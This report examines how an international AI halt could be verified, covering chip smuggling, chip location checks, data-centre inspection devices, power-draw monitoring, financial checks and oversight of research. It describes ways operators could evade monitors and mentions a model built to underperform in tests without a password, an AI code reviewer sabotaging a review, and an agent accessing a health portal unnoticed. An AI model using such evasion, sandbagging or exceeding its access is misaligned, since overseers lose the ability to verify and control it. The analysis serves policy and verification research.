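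The best evidence on how well people can hide chips comes from the smuggling of American chips into China in violation of US export controls. Estimates have grown as the evidence has improved. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. It called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Late in 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million.

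Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China through 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

(Epoch's H100-equivalent differs slightly from MIRI's because, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, it compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers. For chips built like the H100, the two come to much the same thing.)

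Prosecutors and journalists have traced about 45 per cent of the smuggled capacity if the median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if the top of the range is right. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but perhaps not everything. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which sellers must check who their buyers are. It also hopes, but cannot confirm, that officials keep a credible secret estimate of China's computing capacity.

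A worldwide treaty would make some of this easier. Chips hidden from the US government are often not hidden from the Chinese government, which could find most of them if it wanted to comply. But it would be difficult to convince the Americans that China had declared them all. If China declared 700,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Epoch's range would be consistent with full disclosure, but also with China holding back another 900,000. Sales records could settle the matter, but they stop at the first smuggler because smuggling depends on dishonest record-keeping. The supply-chain method is therefore weakest for the chips that inspectors would most want to trace.

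### Chips that report where they are

Smuggling would be much harder to hide if chips could prove their location. The leading method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so an exchange between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, takes at least about 25 thousandths of a second. A faster reply shows that the chip is closer, because a cheater can only slow the reply down.

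The method can therefore prove that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a slow or missing reply proves little, because the chip might be in the wrong country or the network might be down. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report (2026) warns that the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it. The attacker could then load the key onto another computer near the server, and that computer would answer in the chip's place while the chip worked elsewhere.

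*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with several others, including video inspections and inspections by post, on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that timed messages plus physical inspections would be the most feasible combination, but warns that the shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. According to the report, the system would probably produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but fall far short of a complete map of the world's chips. The report proposes that an independent body run the servers and that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after it has changed hands several times.

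Older chips are a bigger problem. Updating their firmware (the built-in software that controls them) might add some location tracking, but owners could refuse the update, and an enforcer can't force an update on a chip it hasn't found. Scher and colleagues think secure mechanisms need another two to five years of development. Retrofitting them to existing chips might then take one or two years, if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

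### American law in late 2026

In the United States, a location requirement was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed it in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had apparently been more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when he asked them about it. Foster added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

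Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The same week, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' locations for government audits.

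The Chip Security Act may be weaker than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and would let the department choose what counts as one. Timed messages would qualify, but so would "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise the customer can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. MIRI's draft reflects the same concern in suggesting that inspectors be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport.

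Even a strict version would do much less than an AI monopoly needs. It applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it would do little about those already smuggled into China. It also leaves out chips inside the United States, where other countries would most want to look.

### Chinese chips and data centres abroad

Location rules on American chips also miss the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the lag in Chinese chips to export controls on chip-making equipment, which make mass production more expensive, and to poorly documented, buggy software. Chinese developers therefore prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, though they can use Chinese ones at extra cost. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory has probably held back production too, but the shortage may ease in the next year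 or two.

The more American controls succeed, the more reason China has to build its own chip supply chain. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it was allowed to ship there. A treaty body with inspectors in Chinese factories could count domestic chips as easily as TSMC's, but a dominant state trying to enforce a monopoly from outside would have no foreign sales records or American tracking software to help it find them.

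Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which may hide who is using the chips but not the chips themselves. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department decided in November 2026 to restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies have rented chips, including Malaysia and Singapore. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that under the new rule, a data centre can need a licence even for chips it already has, if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Officials have to know who the customers are to apply the rule, so the company that runs the data centre becomes an important source of information.

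To find out who those companies are, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*) searched public sources on 193 countries and listed 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies run 18 per cent of the projects, which account for 48 per cent of the investment. Chinese companies run 8 per cent, with 5 per cent of the investment. A government can often order its own companies to hand over records or enforce rules at sites abroad, so the United States has legal access to projects that make up about half of this investment. One industry estimate places another 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity on American soil.

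That figure is uncertain because Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, their data end in the third quarter of 2024, and they expect to have undercounted Chinese projects because some governments don't publicize sensitive ones. Legal authority over a company also doesn't guarantee control, since the host country may order the company to do the opposite.

The finding that may matter most to an enforcer is that researchers working from news reports could identify no operator for 53 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 36 per cent of the investment. An intelligence agency would do better, and a treaty could require every operator to register. But these projects had been publicly announced, and nobody was trying to hide most of the data centres.

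## Can inspectors tell what known data centres are doing?

Inspectors cannot tell what a data centre's chips are computing from its address and owner. The same H100s can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or train a forbidden model, and whichever they are doing, the building looks much the same in satellite images. Inspectors on site could learn far more, but most of the equipment they would need exists only as designs or small experiments.

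*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into four questions. Did the operator do the work it declared? Did that work obey the rules? Did the same chips also do undeclared work? Does anyone have chips that nobody has declared? Inspectors can try to answer the first three at a known site, but finding undeclared chips means searching elsewhere. A cheating operator has to deceive inspectors on only one question and would presumably choose the easiest, so verification is about as reliable as its weakest check.

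The study is a RAND working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews, and it had not been formally peer-reviewed. It covers rules on large-scale AI, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. MIRI's draft treaty starts at 16 chips, and smaller activity can more easily go undetected within the margin of error.

Every check starts from a declaration. Baker and colleagues would have operators report what chips they own and what they use them for, including their model weights, training code, training data and the data users send in. Governments have asked for much less. For example, an American executive order temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). MIRI's draft would require reports from 10^22 operations, a threshold 10,000 times lower.

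No company would willingly give its model weights to inspectors from a rival country, and no army would reveal the questions it asks a military AI system. Inspectors therefore need a way to confirm that a declaration is true without seeing what is in it.

### One check, from declaration to verdict

Two proposals fit together into such a check. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record a data centre's traffic. A July 2025 report from Oxford by Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes a jointly run site where the checking would happen. For a data centre that claims only to answer customers' questions with an approved model, the check would go roughly like this:

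1. The operator declares which model, code and settings it uses, and keeps a full copy of the data that enters and leaves the site.
2. A device on each cable between the chips and the outside world computes a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, altered data gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
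3. The device sends the inspector only the hashes. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that the inspector receives nothing else.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to send the data behind them to the jointly run site, where computers calculate the hashes again. If the operator has changed the data, the hashes won't match.
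5. Computers at the site run the declared model on the recorded questions and compare the results with the recorded answers.
6. If the answers match, software tests whether the work obeyed the rules.
7. The inspector receives the verdict, and the data stays at the site.

The inspector can check a small sample of records because the operator doesn't know in advance which ones the inspector will choose. If a fraction f of the records is false and the inspector challenges k of them, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting an operator that falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, however much traffic the site handled. If only 0.01 per cent of the records were false, the chance would fall to about 27 per cent.

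Harack and colleagues call the checking site a neutral, mutually verified data centre. The parties would build, maintain and secure it together, and neither could read the data inside. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar site where the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the operator's side controls the room, blocks radio signals and stops anyone from carrying data out.

The inspectors would want to keep some of their tests secret so that the operator couldn't prepare for them. The operator might then worry that the tests were meant to extract secrets. Its main protection would be how little information the tests release. If each of the 3,200 challenges ended in "pass" or "fail", the verdicts together would contain at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is far too little to smuggle out a model with hundreds of billions of weights,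 though a series of well-chosen tests might still reveal a military secret.

Because inspectors check the work only after it is done, an operator could use a forbidden model before they found it. Harack and colleagues describe a partial remedy for training, in which hardware would encrypt each finished model and the developer could use it only after it passed the check and the inspecting side released the key. A developer that had spent heavily on training would then have a strong reason to cooperate.

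### What the check would miss

The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose monitors only the cables that leave the site. It is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out, and it would not directly reveal secret work that stayed inside. They recommend adding taps on the links between machines. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all traffic between chips would require redesigning hardware that manufacturers build into the same package as the chips. They also warn that the taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors' equipment has the key.

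Rerunning the work is also inexact. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an honest rerun can give a slightly different answer. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak. In their worst case, the operator of a very large site could send out a whole model this way within days. Better software may close much of this leak. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that is supposed to make a model's answers exactly repeatable with little loss of speed.

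An operator could also invent a plausible record of a training run that never happened, to account for time its chips had spent on something else. Re-running a few segments might not expose the fake record, and Baker and colleagues list tests for fabricated data and code among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

Cankaya and colleagues had simulated parts of the device in software but had not built it. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume that data can leave the building only through the monitored cables, which someone would have to ensure by watching the building.

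### Reading the electricity supply

Inspectors can also catch undeclared work by measuring the chips from outside. Training changes a model's weights in repeated steps, which create a regular pattern in the electric current that a chip draws. The operator controls the chip but not a sensor that the inspectors have clamped around its power cable.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the newest test, and its results are encouraging. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one Nvidia H200 while it was idle, answering prompts or training a model. The monitoring software learned only from recordings of permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. On the test day, it detected all 188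 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Software that instead learns from examples of forbidden work has done less well against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson cites a study by Rahman and Tajdari in which a classifier was 98 per cent accurate overall but caught only 43 per cent of the training hidden by one disguise that was not among its examples.

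The weak point of Kimpson's method is the recording of permitted work. If inspectors leave out something legitimate, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which they will at least notice. But if the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can come to treat training as normal and later miss it, with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors can check for this by running some training themselves to see whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found a way to corrupt the recording that passes this test.

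The experiment was also small, using a model with 168 million weights, at most about a thousandth as many as a large modern model. Kimpson did not test an operator that adapts its disguise to the monitor. False alarms could also become a burden. If 10,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. The rate per chip is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate a hundred times lower would mean eleven an hour.

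Current is a poorer guide to how much computing was done, because the energy an operation uses depends on the operator's choices. Kimpson and colleagues find that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden work. Further checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduce the amount an operator could hide to about 6 per cent of the machine's capacity at best. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would be 6,000 chips, which would reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about two days at the speed MIRI assumes.

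Baker and colleagues have another reason for treating workload classification as a supplement. Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not reveal which model was running or whether anyone had approved it.

### Slowing the links between chips

An enforcer could make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a large model together must exchange data constantly, because each step combines adjustments from all of them. Chips that run a finished model need fast links only within the group that holds its weights. A limit on the links between groups would therefore slow large training runs much more than inference.

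*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link), but only three include re-running declared work.

But the groups may have to be large. Harack and colleagues note that some models run best on many hundreds of chips, and a group that size could complete a banned training run within about a month without using the slow links at all. Distributed training could also defeat the limits on bandwidth. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the worst-case assumption that it will lose little efficiency even between distant data centres. If that assumption is right, the limits would only delay banned training.

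When no check gives enough certainty about what the chips are doing, the remaining option is to switch them off. MIRI's draft provides for this, with continuous checks that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on switching chips off when they argue that control of known sites will remain feasible even if dangerous training needs far fewer chips. Inspectors would monitor each chip separately, so the method would still work as the limit falls, though the cost rises with the number of sites.

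It's true that a chip without power can't train anything, but this argument replaces the question of what inspectors can see with the question of how much lawful computing a government would give up. The worse the inspectors' instruments, the more hospitals, companies and universities would lose their AI services because nobody could prove that the chips running them were doing nothing else.

### Training data and users' questions

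Some rules would concern what a model learns or what people do with it. Baker and colleagues mention a possible ban on certain biological sequences in training data, and requirements to filter users' requests or check a model's answers. Software at the jointly run site could search the declared data for forbidden material. (Checking an operator's code for forbidden new methods is harder, and belongs with the policing of research.)

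These searches would work better for large amounts of data than for small ones. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify that 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily that all of it did, because an operator could train on the rest with very little compute. Harack and colleagues suggest also testing the finished model for abilities it could only have learned from forbidden data. But a developer may be able to build a model that performs badly in tests unless someone enters a password.

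Inspecting inference is also difficult because the same request can be innocent or criminal. A security professional and a hacker might ask an identical question about a weakness in a computer system. Harack and colleagues point out that the model can't tell them apart without knowing who is asking and why, and an inspector with only the text couldn't either.

Using hashes would also reduce users' privacy, even if no inspector ever read a conversation. The hashes are useful only while the original data survives, so the operator would have to store everything users wrote for as long as the agreement required.

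### Customers, payments and rented chips

Cloud providers already know a little about who their customers are. A rival project without its own chips could rent them, and the provider would learn who was paying, how many chips they wanted and for how long. If a rule required providers to check their customers, they would also have to find out who was really behind each account. The American licensing rule of November 2026 already relies on such information.

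Yet Koopmanschap and Barten found customer checks by compute providers in only two of the eight proposals, and financial intelligence in only two. This is surprising, because banks have long done a similar task. Under anti-money-laundering rules, they identify their customers, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to a government agency. The agency matters because each bank sees only its own customers. Cloud providers have the same limitation, so a project that divided its work among several of them could look like a modest customer to each. Only someone with records from all of them would see its full size.

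The forum post *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* (AML stands for anti-money laundering) proposes a public version of such a system. It would combine company registers, hardware purchases, import records, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements to reveal preparations for a large training run. The author calls the idea "very raw" and took the suggested sources from GPT, so the post is at most a starting point. These records would also reveal more about new or hidden sites than about the work inside known ones. Rental contracts and invoices would be more useful for known sites, but they are private, and only a government or a treaty could require providers to report them.

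Payments can also expose a false declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organisation's accounts add up and whether its claimed activities make sense. For example, inspectors would have reason to question a major AI company that said it had spent $1 billion on computing for weather simulations. They regard both checks as supplements because a dishonest firm can forge documents. Forgery is riskier, though, if the firm's employees can report it in confidence.

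Financial checks are weakest against small projects and governments. Renting a few hundred chips for a month would be an ordinary expense for many companies, and a state can train models in its own data centres without paying a cloud provider.

### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues group their methods into six layers. Each could in principle answer all four of their questions, so if one failed, others would still work. The table gives their assessment from July 2025.

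| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Some features exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declaration | Not ready; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters show whether chips did more work than declared, while separate computers re-run samples | Not ready; technical problems remain, and the sensors and trusted computers do not yet exist at scale |
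| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon; success depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |

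The three layers that rely on people are the most available, and the three that rely on equipment would reveal more of the actual computing. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Precise monitoring with external devices might need a sensor or tap for every chip. There are many potential informants at present. Google DeepMind, for example, listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues expect there to be fewer potential informants as AI systems do more of the engineering.

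They found a plausible answer to every weakness they identified in the six layers, but they relied on analysis and did not test the answers against a determined opponent. They say that an operator could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Harack and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic about the timetable. They judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres today, but probably could within a few years (five, in their report's summary chart) if they made a serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install external monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused work, while new security features inside chips would take several years to spread. Sixteen months after the report appeared, Kimpson had tested one chip, and the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed had not yet been demonstrated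 in hardware, so the serious effort does not seem to have begun.

The forecast also depends on cooperation. Harack and colleagues think spying and satellites can reveal the broad outline of a country's AI activity but can't reliably show what its data centres are computing. A treaty body could install taps and sensors in its members' buildings. Without an agreement, a dominant state could inspect its own companies and perhaps the foreign customers who rent from them. It would have to rely on spying for everyone else.

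### Do operators know what their own systems do?

An honest operator can declare only what it knows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August, so for at least a month it could not have reported the access to an inspector.

The case is only weak evidence about secret training. An agent's visit to a website uses almost no computing, but a large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and somebody has to schedule it and pay for it, so an owner is unlikely to overlook one. The case matters more for rules about how people and companies use AI, which a single action can violate.

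Random checks wouldn't help much with such cases. A tap on the operator's network could have kept a fingerprint of the agent's traffic if the traffic passed through it. But if the visit made up one record in a million, 3,200 random challenges would have had about a 0.3 per cent chance of picking it.

The delay also makes it harder to assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or government that reports a violation on its own premises is probably innocent, while one that doesn't may be complicit, because it should be able to spot the violation sooner than an outside inspector. But OpenAI's two-month gap shows that a company may also fail to report a violation because it doesn't know about it. An enforcer that treated every late report as a cover-up would punish honest companies, but dishonest ones would claim ignorance if the enforcer accepted it as an excuse.

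Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and then, if necessary, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. This gives an honest company time to find out what its systems have done, but it also gives a dishonest one time, possibly enough to finish a banned training run.

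## Can forbidden AI research be detected?

An enforcer that controlled every large data centre would still have to worry about better training methods, which let people reach the same capability with fewer chips. A researcher can develop one in an ordinary office, where satellites wouldn't detect the work. Inspectors could probably detect a secret project that employed hundreds of well-known researchers, but probably not a handful of people testing ideas on a few chips, which is how many of the methods in today's models started.

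### Why restrict research at all?

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing would not last without it. They worry about breakthroughs that come with little warning, as well as steady yearly gains in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs far less computing.

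Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can in principle seize existing chips, but they can't make people forget a method.

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
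- distributed training and other ways of evading the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would use less electricity and so make a data centre easier to hide

A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into controlled work, which people could do under monitoring, and prohibited work. Members would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues made the list this long to cover cases such as a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Research on particular uses of AI would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

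### How little computing can a discovery take?

Researchers usually have to test new ideas on chips. If discoveries took thousands of chips, an enforcer could control most research by monitoring chips, without watching the researchers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) investigated whether discoveries take that many. He listed 36 methods used in the main training stage of Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two models whose developers had described their training in detail. From the paper that introduced each method, he estimated how many operations the experiments used and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

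The Transformer's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. MIRI's draft leaves at most 16 H100s unmonitored, and at the speed MIRI assumes, those could repeat the experiments in about 40 minutes. Other methods needed many chips but very little computation, because they only rearrange the arithmetic and can be tested without training a whole model. One technique for splitting a model among chips needed hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

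Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even a limit of eight H100s, or of the total operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 methods. Later work often repeats this result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, for example, reports that around half of the innovations needed less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP.

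The figure for total operations matches Barnett's table, where 18 of the 36 methods used no more than 10^21 FLOP. The figure for chips is less certain, because Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 methods. Fourteen of these used about eight H100s' worth or less, which is 61 per cent of the 23 but only 39 per cent of the 36. Ten of the 13 methods without hardware data used more than 10^22 FLOP, so complete records would probably bring the share below 61 per cent. "About half" is still a reasonable but rough summary.

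MIRI's draft would have exposed few of these discoveries. In Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 methods used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a training run must be reported, and none came near 10^24, the level at which runs are banned. Some of the other 12 might also have escaped notice, because Barnett adds up all the experiments behind each method, while the draft's limits apply to single runs.

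Barnett's figures are probably too low in some ways. They leave out failed experiments, later tests that confirmed methods at larger scale, and unpublished discoveries at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But the researchers could also have managed with less computation if they had been short of chips. The computation used to develop each new method has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that need almost none. If that continued until 2028, the typical method would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop, and limits on chips would then slow research more.

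### Ideas that prove themselves only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives enforcers some reason for hope. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on a small Transformer and found that they made less than a tenfold difference in total.

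They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If the trend continued to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for computing budgets in 2023, an LSTM would need about 350 times as much.

Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text, likewise makes little difference in small runs, but it makes a 3.7-fold difference at 2023 levels of computation. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

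People in the industry report that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint in large ones. A secret laboratory with few chips would therefore struggle to tell which of its ideas were valuable. To find out, it would have to use more chips, which would increase its risk of discovery.

But "few chips" has to mean very few. At MIRI's assumed speed, 16 H100s would reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in nine and a half days. A cluster that the draft leaves alone could therefore work at the scale where the Transformer's 350-fold advantage appears, and could match the 10^23 FLOP behind Chinchilla scaling in about eleven weeks. Some of those runs might break the reporting rule, but inspectors would notice only if they knew about the cluster. The protection is stronger for ideas that help only at 10^25 FLOP or more.

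The 350-fold figure is also a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that the multiples could be sensitive to how well they measured the LSTM's trend. Still, an eightfold advantage at the smallest scale would have been hard to overlook.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different doubt.

The paper suggests that growing computing budgets may have led developers to methods that favour large scale. Under a halt, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on small machines, and past discoveries can't show how many such methods exist.

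### Twenty-eight ways to watch research

If chips don't reveal the research, inspectors have to watch people and organisations. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and hidden data centres. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek would be very good at AI, but inspectors would know it well and it would generally obey the law. Academics and others with few resources might continue for ideological reasons, but Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach.

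His 28 methods fall into four groups according to what they target:

| Target | Methods | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants | Someone must talk or arouse suspicion |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, monitoring of work devices | Miss work done elsewhere |
| Known chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do | Miss hidden chips |
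| The spread of know-how | 3 | Securing algorithms and the most capable models | Delay a rival without revealing it |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks on code and on the use of AI models. These could keep most information private and involve a human only when something looked wrong. He also thinks checking large training runs for new methods would be especially valuable. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and one that would become harder if AI systems could do the research themselves. He is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

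### Finding a secret project

Scher would model rewards for informants on the American program for reporting securities fraud, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. But those rewards come out of the penalties, and a secret government laboratory would be hard to fine, so a treaty body would probably need its own reward fund. Article X of MIRI's draft adds protection for informants and their families, including asylum, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation.

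Rewards work better against large projects. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 300 people would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within the year, but a project with ten only a 10 per cent chance. A government would choose its most loyal staff, so the real chances could be much lower.

Article IX would also let American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's home country could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher, but if the home country is running a secret project, the researcher would be answering questions about it under that government's supervision.

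Scher suggests funding research into better lie detection. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for their staff, though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. False alarms would be a serious problem because most people tested would be innocent. If 50 of 5,000 researchers were doing banned work, a test that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest would flag 40 violators and 495 innocent people. Scher would use weak results like these only to prompt further investigation.

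Inspectors could also track where researchers work. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because there are so few of them. But the halt itself would make this evidence harder to interpret, since many researchers would be changing jobs and publishing less because their old work had become illegal. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate with tracking. MIRI's draft suggests paying researchers to do other work, and cites the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful employment.

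If inspectors suspected a particular site, they could ask to search it. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search might well turn up evidence. But the draft requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which lets the United States or China block a search of its own laboratories. It also caps these inspections at 20 a year in each member's territory, which is not many if a suspect site can be a rented office.

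The suspected country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but researchers could delete their files or send them elsewhere over the internet. Scher suggests international search warrants instead, perhaps approved by a judge whose appointment the country had accepted.

### Inside the organisations that declare themselves

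A company such as OpenAI could keep selling access to its existing models during a halt, but inspectors would have to check that it did nothing more. MIRI's draft would place American and Chinese auditors in selected high-risk organisations. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, but research is harder to supervise than a reactor because an auditor would have to understand what hundreds of people were working on. The company would also have to trust foreign auditors with its secrets.

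Monitoring software could track researchers' work more closely. Many employers already record what staff do on their work computers, and Scher would extend this to high-risk researchers and have outside inspectors oversee it. Automated analysis could screen the data first so that inspectors wouldn't have to read everything. A researcher could avoid the software by using another computer, so Scher also describes secured offices where nobody may bring a personal device. Researchers could still work at home, where the draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents.

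In automated code review, an AI system would screen all of an organisation's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. The system could report that a file contained a new training algorithm without showing the file to inspectors. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors would need proof that the review took place every time, and the AI system would have to be competent, hard to trick and not prone to sabotaging the review. He also notes that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge, so it is easy to leave out of the files the system sees.

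Under pre-registration, researchers in high-risk fields would submit their plans before starting. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but also, someone caught doing banned work could no longer claim they didn't know the rules, because they would have had to bypass registration as well.

Forbidden AI research is hard to detect because it is hard to predict where research will lead. For example, the use of byte-pair encoding to split text into word fragments comes from a 2015 paper on translating rare words. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use this method. A reviewer reading the research plan in 2015 would have had good reason to class it as an ordinary application and approve it.

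Pre-publication review happens after the research is done, when the results are known and easier to judge. It resembles the American laws that keep nuclear weapons research and some patents secret. It can stop a dangerous method from spreading, but it can't stop the person who found the method from using it, and a secret project would never submit its work. Researchers who defy the rules on principle might publish openly, and inspectors could then find them by reading the literature, which nuclear inspectors already do.

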